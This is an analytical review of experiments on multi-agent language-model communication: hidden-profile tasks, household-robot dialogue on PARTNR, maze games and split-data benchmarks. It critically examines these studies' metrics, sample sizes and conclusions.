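reported pₖ = ½ + c(pₖ − ½) + λ(pₖ₋₁ − ½),

where pₖ is the speaker's correct probability and pₖ₋₁ is the previous message. If c is above 1, the speaker is overconfident. If λ is above 0, the speaker leans towards whatever its partner just reported.

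Suppose c and λ are both 1. In the example above, Bob should report 0.55 but reports 0.75. Alice expects either 0.55 or 0.85, and 0.75 is closer to 0.85, so she concludes that b₂ is +1. She then calculates a final probability of 0.95 instead of the correct 0.45.

Software can correct errors this regular. An observer of many past conversations would notice that when Alice announced 0.70 and Bob followed with 0.75, action 1 was right only 55% of the time. Software could then replace Bob's 0.75 with 0.55 before Alice sees it. Shi and colleagues proved that this correction recovers the exact probability if, after any given previous message, different correct probabilities always lead to different reports. In practice, they train a small neural network for each round on past cases to estimate how often each action is right, given the raw report and the previous corrected message. This works only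 where the right answers to past cases are available.

They tested it on a maze game that Davidson, Fourney and colleagues introduced in *The Collaboration Gap* (2025). Two agents each see a different half of the squares in a 6 × 6 maze with a single correct path. They exchange four messages before each move, and one wrong move ends the game. Shi and colleagues first trained small neural networks to play. The networks' success rate rose over the four rounds when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged proposed moves.

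They then had GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano play 30 mazes ten times each. GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better when it stated probabilities than when it proposed moves, and the other three did about the same or worse. Applying a correction learned from 100 other mazes to the stated probabilities at least doubled every model's average success rate after four rounds. The corrected teams still did far worse than the small networks trained on the game.

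Some of this improvement had little to do with communicating uncertainty. Because the path runs from the top left to the bottom right, the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues therefore tried a cruder fix, replacing a model's message with a 50% chance each for down and right only when the model favoured up or left. For GPT-5.4-nano, this worked about as well as the learned correction, so much of that model's gain probably came from learning which moves are rare. For GPT-5, the learned correction did slightly better after several rounds, which is some evidence that the finer detail in the probabilities helped.

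Another way to get a probability from a model is to ask for its move ten times and count the answers. For GPT-4.1-mini, this method did better than the stated probabilities and roughly matched the corrected ones. For GPT-5.4-nano, it was no better than asking once, and the corrected probabilities did better on average.

The stated confidence of newer models may need correction too. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated. In Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues' *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave itself an average chance of 61.7% of resolving open conjectures in geometric analysis, but resolved 10.3% of them. It did tend to give higher estimates to the conjectures it resolved. A learned correction could therefore help, since it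 can lower estimates that are too high as long as they rank the cases sensibly.

Shi and colleagues also let GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano read each other's full replies, including any reasoning or explanation. Success fell to nearly zero in every round, although a full reply could contain everything a probability does and more. Yet GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% of these mazes when it sees the whole map. The models chose what to write in their replies, so the test does not show that raw facts make bad messages. Shi and colleagues did not test a message consisting only of half of a 6 × 6 map, which fits in 36 characters.

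## Does dialogue align the world models of simulated household robots?

In May 2026, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür tested whether two robots would use free-form messages to build the same picture of a house. When the robots could talk, they chose the same action at the same moment far less often, but they completed fewer tasks. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür blame the content of the messages, because about two-thirds of the references were to things neither robot had seen. Success fell sharply for two of the three models tested, but the evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the fall.

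### The tasks and the message channel

The chores come from *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), a set of 100,000 household tasks for a robot and a person to do together. A language model often plays the person. Some tasks have no constraints, such as moving all the dirty plates to the sink. Others require a certain order or position, or include a step like washing that only one partner can do. Software turns each instruction into a list of conditions. If the robots must put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the shelves, the software checks both positions and the order. A team succeeds only if it meets every condition, and its partial completion is the share of conditions it meets.

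Dongre and Hakkani-Tür used 100 of these tasks and three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Built-in routines carried out each action a model chose, so no task failed because of a physical mistake such as dropping a cup. The robots had up to 10,000 simulator steps per task. Each model saw its own robot's record of the house, its own past thoughts and actions, and any messages from its partner.

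The experiment compared silent robots with robots that had one of two message channels. In the first channel, sending a message used up one step and took the place of a physical action. In the second, a robot could send a message alongside each action, and its partner saw the message the next time it chose an action. The standard prompt for the first channel told the robots to write only when necessary. For Sonnet, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also tried each channel with a prompt that encouraged more messages.

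### Measuring overlap

Call the robots A and B, and let V_A and V_B be the sets of things each has seen. The observation overlap is the number of things both have seen divided by the number that at least one has seen:

|V_A ∩ V_B| / |V_A ∪ V_B|.

The belief overlap uses the same formula on the robots' belief sets, which also include everything a partner has mentioned. The alignment gap is the belief overlap minus the observation overlap, so it is zero for silent robots and positive if messages make the belief sets more similar.

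Suppose a house contains an apple, a book, a cup, a lamp and a kettle. A has seen the apple and the book, and B has seen only the apple. A then writes, "I've found the book. We still need the cup, the lamp and the kettle."

| | A's set | B's set | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things seen | apple, book | apple | 1/2 |
| Beliefs, counting every mention | apple, book | all five | 2/5 |
| Beliefs, counting only the book | apple, book | apple, book | 1 |

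The alignment gap is 2/5 − 1/2 = −0.1, so this sensible message counts as harmful. This happens because the formula adds the cup, lamp and kettle to B's beliefs but not to A's, even though A mentioned them. If B replies by naming the same three objects, both sets contain all five and the overlap rises to 1. Two robots that repeat the same false claim to each other can therefore score as perfectly aligned.

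Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also calculate the gap using only grounded mentions, which refer to things that the sender or the receiver has observed. In the example, this gives 1 − 1/2 = +0.5. The grounded gap cannot be negative, because anything a grounded mention adds to the receiver's set is either already in the sender's set or something the receiver has seen for itself.

Message novelty is the share of the things mentioned in a message that the sender has seen and the receiver has not. A's message has a novelty of 1/4, since only the book qualifies. Belief-sensitive messaging is this share minus the share expected if the sender had picked at random from the things it had seen. Half of the things A has seen are new to B, so A's score is 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4. The score is negative because A listed three objects that the robots still had to find. A mentioned nothing that both had seen, although Dongre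 and Hakkani-Tür interpret a negative score as a tendency to mention what both robots already know.

### What happened when the robots could talk

The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Conflict" is how often the two robots chose the same action with the same target, as a share of the moments when both were choosing a new action.

| Channel | Success | Partial completion | Conflict | Messages per task | Observation overlap | Belief overlap |
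|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.706 | 0.755 | 0.941 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Costed | 0.529 | 0.716 | 0.015 | 3.76 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Costed, encouraged | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.000 | 4.18 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Free | 0.412 | 0.520 | 0.224 | 13.35 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Free, encouraged | 0.392 | 0.410 | 0.014 | 19.15 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

All three models did worse with costed messages than in silence:

| Model | Change in success | Change in partial completion | Change in conflict |
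|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.177 | −0.039 | −0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.368 | −0.331 | −0.602 |
| Mistral Large | −0.050 | −0.012 | −0.405 |

With costed messages, Sonnet's success rate fell much more than its partial completion. The averages imply that failed tasks were about 17% complete for silent robots and about 40% complete for robots with costed messages. This fits a pattern that Dongre and Hakkani-Tür saw in the logs, where one robot reported that a stage was finished, the other confirmed it, and both stopped with part of the task still to do. Silent robots kept working on the same tasks and finished them.

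When messages were free and encouraged, the tasks that teams failed were about 3% complete on average. These teams tended either to finish a task or to get almost nothing done.

Letting the robots send messages without using up steps did not help. This is not very surprising, because when messages did use steps, the robots sent fewer than four per task out of a budget of 10,000 steps, so the change could save very little time. The robots sent about three and a half times as many messages after the change, but the new prompt also presented the channel more prominently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of messages no longer using steps.

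To explain the harm, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür sorted the things the robots mentioned by who had seen them at the time.

| Who had seen it | Costed messages | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Both robots | 110 | 95 |
| Only the sender | 59 | 31 |
| Only the receiver | 5 | 4 |
| Neither robot | 337 | 245 |
| Total | 511 | 375 |

In both cases, about two-thirds of the mentions were of things neither robot had seen, and the share ranged from 60% to 69% across all conditions. The alignment gap was −0.15 for costed messages and −0.05 for free ones when every mention was counted, but +0.19 and +0.06 when only grounded mentions were. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that grounded dialogue brings the robots' beliefs together, but that references to unseen things cancel this gain and lower success.

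### A pineapple and a kettle

In one episode, the robots had to put the toy pineapple next to the toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. The silent pair met a third of the conditions, while the pair with costed messages met all of them. The four-legged robot said it would put the pineapple down first and asked the humanoid to wait for instructions, and the humanoid agreed. About 300 steps later, the four-legged robot reported which counter the pineapple was on and gave the exact command for putting the food beside it. It then reported that both toys were in place and said it was time to move them to the shelves.

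These messages gave a location, but they were mostly about who would do what and in which order. In this case the robots seem to have gained a plan more than a set of facts, and the overlap measures cannot show that.

In the failed episode, the robots had to bring an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway one after another, then put all three on a chair in the dining room. The silent pair completed 83% of the task. The pair with free messages exchanged 34 and completed none of the task.

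At the first step, the four-legged robot said that the kettle was already in the entryway, while the humanoid said that it could not find the kettle. They then swapped claims, with the humanoid confirming that the kettle had been moved and the four-legged robot saying that it did not know where the kettle was. The humanoid "corrected" the four-legged robot, which accepted that this stage was complete. Neither could find the lamp, so they agreed to skip it, and later they skipped the backpack too. In the end, the humanoid said that it had collected the kettle from the entryway and was placing it on a chair.

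Dongre and Hakkani-Tür say that no electric kettle was in the simulation at any step. This is hard to reconcile with the silent pair's score, because the instruction treats the three objects alike, so a pair with no kettle to move should have completed at most two-thirds of the task. Perhaps the kettle existed but the talking robots never found it.

The two robots in this episode clearly talked each other into a false belief, but the overlap measures hardly register it. The software that counts mentions looks for the simulator's names, such as "toy_pineapple_0", while these robots mostly wrote "the kettle" or "the lamp". The measures also track only whether a robot has heard of an object, not where it thinks the object is, so two robots that place the same kettle in different rooms count as fully agreeing about it.

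### Did mentions of unseen things cause the failures?

Among Sonnet's four talking conditions, the two that lost more alignment had higher success rates. The alignment gap was −0.15 in both costed conditions, which had success rates of 0.529 and 0.471, and −0.05 and −0.07 in the free conditions, which had success rates of 0.412 and 0.392. Four conditions are too few to show that alignment does harm, but they do not support the claim that losing it explains the failures. A direct test would remove the ungrounded mentions from the messages and run the same tasks again.

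Many of these mentions were probably harmless. Both robots read the same instruction, so they can sensibly discuss a pineapple before either has found it. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür label the category "hallucinated or forecasted". Mentioning an unseen object has no lasting effect on the alignment gap if the receiver later finds it, and it improves the gap if only the sender finds it.

The successful pineapple episode suggests that the software also missed things the robots had seen. The software classified three of the seven mentions in the episode's last two messages as things that neither robot had observed. One of those messages says that the two toys are next to each other on the counter. The software counted one of the three things mentioned in that message as unobserved, although the robots went on to complete the task with these same toys.

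To check the counts, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read 60 of the messages. It found 206 mentions where the software had found 63, and it classified 82% of them as referring to objects neither robot had seen, compared with 67% for the software. So the software does not seem to overstate how common such mentions are. But many of the extra mentions were of objects named in the instruction, which are not evidence of hallucination. The software had caught 73% of the mentions in the costed messages but only 15% of those in the free messages, so the overlap figures for free messages are based on a small share of the mentions in them.

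The same problem affects the scores for belief-sensitive messaging. Sonnet scored −0.085 with costed messages, which Dongre and Hakkani-Tür take to mean that the robots favoured things both already knew. If that score comes from the totals in the table above, about 20% of what a sender had seen was new to its partner. But of the 169 mentions of things the sender had seen, 59 (35%) were of things new to the partner. So when the robots talked about things they had seen, they favoured those that were new to the partner.

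Free messages scored −0.232, or slightly below zero after a similar correction. The logs support this result, since the robots kept sending nearly identical status updates. Status updates scored −0.194 in this setting, whereas they had been about as informative as a random choice of things to mention when messages were not free.

### What counts as conflict

The fall in conflict from 0.941 to 0.015 may not reflect a great improvement in teamwork, because the measure counts only identical choices made at the same moment. Two robots rarely choose at the same moment, since their actions take different amounts of time. Szlatincsán and colleagues note this about their own version of the tasks. The conflict rate may therefore depend on a handful of decisions per task, including the first, when two copies of one model with similar prompts could easily both decide to explore the kitchen.

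Messages also lower the conflict rate automatically. When sending a message counts as an action, a robot that is writing one cannot conflict with a partner that is walking. A new message can also make the receiver choose its next action sooner, which changes when the software checks for conflict.

Two robots can choose the same action without wasting effort, since they may be walking to the same table to fetch different plates. They can also waste a lot of effort when their actions differ, as when one picks up the cup that the other is on its way to get. Silent robots made identical choices 94% of the time and still completed more tasks than any of the talking teams, so those choices can't have done them much harm.

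### How many tasks were there?

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür say in one place that Sonnet's results cover 80 tasks and in another that they cover 100. They explain that they dropped 20 tasks that never properly ended in at least one of the dialogue conditions. But a success rate of 0.706 on 80 tasks would mean 56.5 successes. All five rates fit a sample of 51 tasks, with 36, 27, 24, 21 and 20 successes.

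Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's later poster at the SIGDIAL 2026 conference repeats the figures without explaining the sample. It also gives the limit as 2,000 simulator steps instead of 10,000, although the pineapple episode took 6,869.

If the sample was 51 tasks, Sonnet completed nine fewer of them with costed messages. The evidence for Mistral Large is weaker still, because its drop of 0.05 is only four tasks out of 80. If talking made no difference and four tasks changed outcome, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. The paper reports that the drops in success are significant at the 1% level, but Mistral's can't be if the robots attempted each task once per condition. Haiku's drop of 0.368 is too large to dismiss in this way, and Sonnet did worse than its silent baseline in all four talking conditions.

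### How much could talking have helped?

Silent robots ended with an observation overlap of 0.92. Taken at face value, this means they had seen nearly all the same things by the end and had little left to tell each other. Talking could still have saved time earlier. For example, a robot that finds the apple at step 3,000 would have benefited from hearing about it at step 500.

The figure may also reflect little of what the robots knew about the objects they had to find. In the task set from which these 100 tasks came, Szlatincsán and colleagues counted an average of 11.7 rooms, 56.3 pieces of furniture and 5.4 objects per task. Two robots that knew every room and piece of furniture but had not seen a single object in common could therefore have an overlap of about 93%. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür are inconsistent about what the robots knew at the start. They say the robots' records had nothing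 in common, but also that both contained the layout of the rooms. In Chang and colleagues' original version, the planners know the layout from the start, and the robot also receives what the simulated human sees. If the dialogue experiment kept either feature, the silent robots would have had a high overlap without exploring much.

Comparing silent robots with a centralised baseline is a better way to judge the room for improvement. Chang and colleagues made this comparison with Llama 3.1 70B.

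| Who plans | Success | Simulator steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 0.73 | 2,519 |
| Two silent agents | 0.73 | 3,295 |
| One planner controlling both, with both agents' observations | 0.74 | 2,298 |
| One planner controlling both, with every object's location known | 0.74 | 1,347 |

Pooling all the observations and making all the decisions in one place raised success by only one percentage point. Even giving the model the location of everything did not raise it further. The model failed for other reasons, such as leaving out steps, doing them in the wrong order or putting objects on the wrong furniture. People completed 93% of the tasks, so nearly all of them could be done.

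The number of steps could fall much more. Two silent agents took longer than one agent alone, while a planner that controlled both needed 30% fewer steps than the silent pair. Similarly, human pairs succeeded no more often than individuals but took 2,370 steps on average instead of 3,047.

When Szlatincsán and colleagues merged the robots' object records, Gemini and DeepSeek likewise took less time, but their success rates hardly changed. These tasks are therefore poorly suited to showing whether sharing facts can raise success rates, since telling a robot where the apple is will mostly save it a search.

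The lack of room for improvement explains why talking might not help, but not why it did harm. The theorem on free communication implies that robots making the best use of the channel could have ignored every unhelpful message. Instead, the messages led Sonnet and Haiku to act worse, most visibly when they trusted false reports that a job was done.

### Other talking robots

Earlier embodied systems had more hopeful results. Mandi, Jain and Song (2023), in *RoCo*, had robot arms discuss a strategy before planning their movements, and tested them on six tasks. *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced CoELA, an agent that drafts a message and then decides whether to send it or do something else. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür note that both papers reported higher success from communication, but on simplified tasks.

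*LLawCo* (Zhou, Gan and Cherian, 2026) adapted both methods to the PARTNR tasks, where they did less well. It compared the methods with silent agents and with a simpler method that makes talking one of the actions an agent can choose. In its version of RoCo, the agents exchange three rounds of messages at the start and then work in silence. The table shows success rates on 1,000 tasks.

| Model | Silent | RoCo | CoELA | Talking as an action |
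|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

This test has a much larger sample than Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's, and its results are mixed. The simple method, which is closest to their costed messages, lowered the small Llama model's success rate by 13 points and raised Qwen 3's by 6. The changes for the other two models were small enough to be due to chance. The silent result for the larger Llama model exactly matches Chang and colleagues' published figures, so Zhou and colleagues may have reused it instead of rerunning the tasks.

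Size does not explain which models benefit from talking, since the 70B Llama model did best in silence and gained nothing from any of the three methods. Age might explain it, but the two experiments included only two models from 2025, too few to establish a trend. All five models from 2024 did worse with a simple message channel than without one, although the drop was small for two of them. The 2025 models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, did about the same or better with the channel.

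Dialogue sometimes shortened tasks. With Gemma 3, the three opening rounds of RoCo cut the average task from 3,547 steps to 1,838, while success fell only from 0.59 to 0.56. Some of this reduction may come from teams giving up early rather than working more efficiently.

Zhou and colleagues also trained agents to communicate better. The model reviewed its failed tasks and wrote five general rules, such as keeping accurate track of where objects are. It then trained on successful runs that followed the rules. Trained agents that could talk beat the silent baseline with three of the four models, and Qwen 3 reached a success rate of 0.74. However, the silent agents had not received this training, so the gain may have little to do with talking. Training also greatly helped silent agents in Chang and colleagues' work, where an 8B Llama model reached 0.70 after training on successful runs by the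 70B model. Zhou and colleagues' trained 8B model, which could talk, reached only 0.57, though it had no larger model to learn from.

Tests on other tasks found clearer benefits from communication. In *MECoBench* (2026), switching off communication lowered every model's performance, and the drop was much larger when the steps had to happen in sequence. The benefit of communication also grew with team size. Replacing messages with a shared memory improved performance on tasks that agents could do in parallel, but reduced it on sequential ones. Perhaps a shared record is enough to tell agents what the others have found, but they need more explicit communication to time their actions.

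*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, which are much newer than the models in Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's experiment. The researchers removed the agents' messages, memory and reasoning one at a time, and removing messages harmed coordination most. The agents had used messages to agree on what to do together, who should act and when. These benchmarks differ from PARTNR in both tasks and models, so they do not show that Gemini 3.1 Pro would avoid the mistakes Sonnet made with the kettle.

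Having a plan in advance does not always remove the need to talk. *AgentWorld* (2026) gave some silent teams a human-written plan. These agents could get stuck waiting for a teammate to finish a step, with no way to check on its progress or change the plan. Silent agents without a plan responded to what they saw.

Good individual messages may not be enough either. In *CRAFT* (2026), several agents who each see part of a target structure have to direct its construction. Frontier models scored higher than other models on how well their messages described positions (0.83 against 0.66) and took account of what others knew (0.64 against 0.50), but their teams completed less of the structure (39% against 53%). Successful turns differed from failed ones in whether the messages, taken together, contained enough information to choose the right move, not in the quality of each agent's messages.

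## Can language models combine information that is split among them?

In the household tasks, a planner that knew where every object was succeeded only slightly more often than two silent robots, so sharing facts could do little to raise the success rate. Other experiments use tasks that no team member can solve alone but that the team can solve by combining what its members know. On these tasks, the centralised baseline usually scores far above the silent one, so talking could improve results a lot. Language models mostly did better after talking, but most teams still did much worse than a single model that had all the facts.

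### Hidden profiles

Psychologists have given people such tasks since 1985, when Stasser and Titus published *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. In a hidden-profile task, everyone in a group gets the same facts, which favour a wrong option, and each member also gets facts that nobody else has. Only all the facts together show which option is best. Chu and Shen summarise this research as showing that human groups talk more about what everyone already knows than about what only one member knows, and so miss the right option.

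Chance alone could produce some of this bias. Suppose each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact all four know then comes up 76% of the time, and a fact only one knows comes up 30% of the time. If the answer depends on four private facts, one per person, all four come up less than 1% of the time.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned the method into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for language models. In one of them, four village leaders must decide where to evacuate. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has well-supplied hotels, and that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that the school at North Hill lacks privacy and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails there. Each leader knows one further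 fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The water will flood the bridge and the fire has cut off the tunnel, so the villagers should drive to North Hill. The four facts are complementary evidence. A leader who knows only that a fire has stopped the truck can't tell which route is affected.

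GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks. Li and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-4.1 chose correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with one agent's share. The scores therefore measure how well agents pool facts when the correct choice depends on it, and are little evidence of how well they make ordinary decisions.

Li and colleagues wrote three tasks and used them to compare GPT-4.1 with groups of four people who chatted for up to 15 minutes. The table shows how often individual members chose correctly.

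| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about half of the gap for people and about a third of it for GPT-4.1. With three options, as in the evacuation task, random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the GPT-4.1 agents did worse than that after their discussion.

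On the full benchmark, 15 models averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while a single model with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Discussion still helped, since no model was right more than 22% of the time beforehand. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 45 points and reached 67.1%, while GPT-5 Nano gained nothing. The GPT-5 models did not clearly beat the older and smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, although at least one of them ran with minimal reasoning. I found no rerun on models from late 2026.

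### Where the facts get lost

To test whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, Li and colleagues had software put everything an agent knew into its first message. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 then scored 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 98.2%. So these models could use the facts once they had them, but had failed to share them. The prompt probably contributed, because it told agents to keep each turn to one or two sentences. An agent in the evacuation task knows eight facts and can't tell which one the others don't know.

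Longer discussions did not solve this. GPT-4.1's score on the three handwritten tasks peaked at 23.3% with 15 rounds of discussion and was 13.3% with 20, though a difference that small could be chance. Telling one of the four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Gemini's agents usually found the answer without a dissenter, and adding one seems to have led them to abandon it.

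A short procedure worked better. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Each then sums up the evidence and votes. GPT-4.1 scored 80.0% this way, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 74.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.7%. Li and colleagues compare these scores with baselines of 3.7%, 4.3% and 17.3%, which look too low. In the dissenter test, Flash-Lite averaged 66.7% when there were no dissenters, on what seem to be three of the same 18 tasks. Even if it scored zero on the other 15, its average would be about 11%, above the reported 4.3%. The models' scores on the whole benchmark, about 34% for GPT-4.1, 39% for Flash-Lite and 55% for Flash, are probably a fairer comparison. Measured against those, the procedure still seems to help a good deal.

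HiddenBench gives each agent a short list of facts, but agents at work more often have to find the important facts in long documents before they can share them. *TeamGym* (2026) tests searching and sharing separately, using legal, financial, medical and software cases. It compares a single model that has all the key facts, a team whose members each receive some of them, and a team whose members receive documents that contain them. The difference in performance between the single model and the first team measures what is lost in communication, and the difference between the two teams measures what is lost in searching.

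### Computing an answer from split data

In HiddenBench, the reasoning is easy once the agents have shared the facts. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added tasks where the team must also do a calculation. Each agent received an equal share of some data, and the team had to produce a result such as the largest number, a running total or a sorted list. The benchmark used 30 tasks and teams of 2 to 100 agents, which could send direct messages, broadcast to everyone or leave files in a shared folder. Averaged over all these conditions, three open models from 2025 had success rates of 36.9% (DeepSeek-V3.1), 16.9% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 8.2% (Qwen3-Next-80B).

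A run counted as successful only if every agent output the whole answer correctly. Liu and colleagues also gave partial credit, and they conclude from the difference between the two scores that agents collect the information but fail to integrate it. On the simplest tasks, for instance, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a partial score of 88.0% and a success rate of 62.0%.

I don't think the difference shows this. On the simplest tasks, the partial score is the share of agents whose answer is close enough to the truth. If 99 of 100 agents report the right maximum, the partial score is 99% and the run still fails, perhaps because the last agent never received a message. On the hardest tasks, teams of 50 or more never succeeded but had partial scores of 8–16%. The score on these tasks is the share of all items that belong to the longest sequence in the right order, whether or not those items are adjacent.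 A random ordering of 400 numbers would score about 9%.

The logs are better evidence, and they show more problems with gathering information than with integrating it. Liu and colleagues sorted 301 runs, 153 of which succeeded, by what went wrong. In 112 runs, an agent submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others. In 90, the agents submitted different answers, and in 86, an agent had all the data but still calculated wrongly. A run could have several of these problems. If the labels apply only to failed runs, about three-quarters of the failures involved an early submission, and more than half involved a miscalculation by an agent that had all the data.

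Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent. The table shows success rates for GPT-OSS-120B on the easiest and hardest of their three levels.

| Number of shares of data | Easiest: one agent | Easiest: team | Hardest: one agent | Hardest: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

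The total amount of data grows with the team, so large teams fail partly because their problem is larger, and the single agent also gets worse as the data grows. The team figures don't match others in the same paper. The figures behind this table give GPT-OSS-120B pairs an average of 61.7%, while the paper elsewhere reports 34.4%. The single agent does better than either figure. Developers often split work among agents because there is too much data for one model to handle at once, but here splitting the data did not improve results at any team size.

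### When discussion corrects mistakes

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, found cases where a team with split information did better than one model with all of it. They used three kinds of task:

- **Numerical menus.** Two agents plan a menu for two guests. Each knows the stock of about half the ingredients and how much one guest would enjoy each dish.
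- **Verbal menus.** The agents know the stock as before, but instead of numerical ratings each has an incomplete description of both guests, covering things like allergies and favourite cuisines.
- **Task allocation.** Three agents divide up ten tasks. Each knows its own resources, its own efficiency at each task and part of the shared budget. All three can make proposals, and one of them takes the final decision.

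Software can calculate the maximum reward for each task, so a team's score is the percentage of that maximum it earns. A plan that uses more than is available scores 0. The agents had up to six rounds to talk, while the centralised baseline decided at once. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' internal reasoning, so the scores may understate what these models could do.

| Model | Numerical menus: dialogue / centralised | Verbal menus: dialogue / centralised | Task allocation: dialogue / centralised |
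|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.6 / 96.7 | 56.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4 / 97.4 | 78.5 / 92.5 | 53.5 / 79.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6 / 95.7 | 65.0 / 75.6 | 60.1 / 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.1 / 94.6 | 28.2 / 84.6 | 49.7 / 40.5 |

On numerical menus, having to talk barely lowered GPT-5.1's score. Its score on verbal menus was much lower because 40% of them were infeasible and scored 0. The feasible ones averaged about 93% of the maximum, as good as the centralised baseline, which suggests that the agents could convey the guests' tastes in words. Most of the infeasible menus needed ingredients that were not in stock, even though the agents received the stock as numbers in both versions. Perhaps they spent so much of the conversation on the guests that they neglected the ingredients.

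On task allocation, GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better in dialogue than centrally. These small differences could be chance. But when the models could use a solver and a calculator, GPT-4.1-mini scored 68.0 in dialogue and 44.8 centrally, a difference much less likely to be chance. To explain it, Wang and colleagues added a condition in which several agents, all with the full information, discussed the plan.

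| Model | One agent, full information | Discussion, full information | Discussion, split information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 91.7 | 95.5 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 87.8 | 53.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.5 | 79.5 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40.5 | 55.0 | 49.7 |

For GLM-4.7, discussion added 21.0 points when everyone had the full information, and splitting the information lowered the score by 19.4. These effects nearly cancel, so someone comparing only the first and last columns would miss both. GPT-5.1 gained only 3.9 points from discussion, because it made few mistakes without it, and lost 15.3 from the split.

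Discussion can correct mistakes because a plan is much easier to check than to find. With ten tasks, three agents, and the option of leaving a task undone, there are over a million possible allocations. To check one, an agent only has to add up what the plan requires of it. In one failed run, the single model noted that a plan required 7 units of time from an agent that had only 6, marked this as not allowed, and submitted the plan anyway. When a team discussed the same problem, an agent rejected a proposal because it exceeded that agent's limits.

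A single model might also have caught the error by rechecking its own plan, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. Their centralised baseline had one attempt, while the teams had up to six rounds, so the gain may come from the extra checking rather than from having several agents.

The solver test also shows a team failing to act on information it had. The solver computes the best plan from an agent's current beliefs about the resources. On task allocation, the last plan it gave the GPT-5.1 agents would have scored 96.7 on average, so they must have exchanged nearly everything they needed. But they never adopted the solver's plan exactly, and the plans they chose averaged 76.1.

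### Agreeing on what the words refer to

A team can also fail because its members describe the same thing differently. Davidson and colleagues studied this with the maze game that Shi and colleagues later adapted. They tested 32 models on 6 × 6 mazes. Each model worked alone with the full map, alone with two half-maps that together show everything, and with a copy of itself, each holding one half-map. The pairs had up to 50 turns, had to agree on every move and could write whatever they liked. The score is roughly the share of the correct path to the goal that they covered.

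Nearly every model did worse as a pair than alone, even though each agent could have sent its whole half-map in one short message and then done exactly what a single model does. Pairs of Grok 3 Mini scored 0.90 and pairs of o3 0.88, while pairs of GPT-4.1 scored 0.55 and pairs of GPT-4.1-mini 0.39. All these models are from 2025.

In one game between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. Neither noticed the mismatch because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order. When the second agent reported a wall at (1,2), the first agreed to treat an open square on its own map as a wall. The agents had described their maps and trusted each other, but the exchange made the first agent's world model less accurate. Agents in the two-coin task make the same mistake if they disagree about what a bit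 means.

The opening message made a big difference. Teams of o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. When o3 began, it wrote out its whole half-map with labelled rows and columns and asked about the squares it could not see. GPT-4.1-mini tended to open by suggesting a first step. In a game that GPT-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly copied its partner's style and mentioned only nearby squares.

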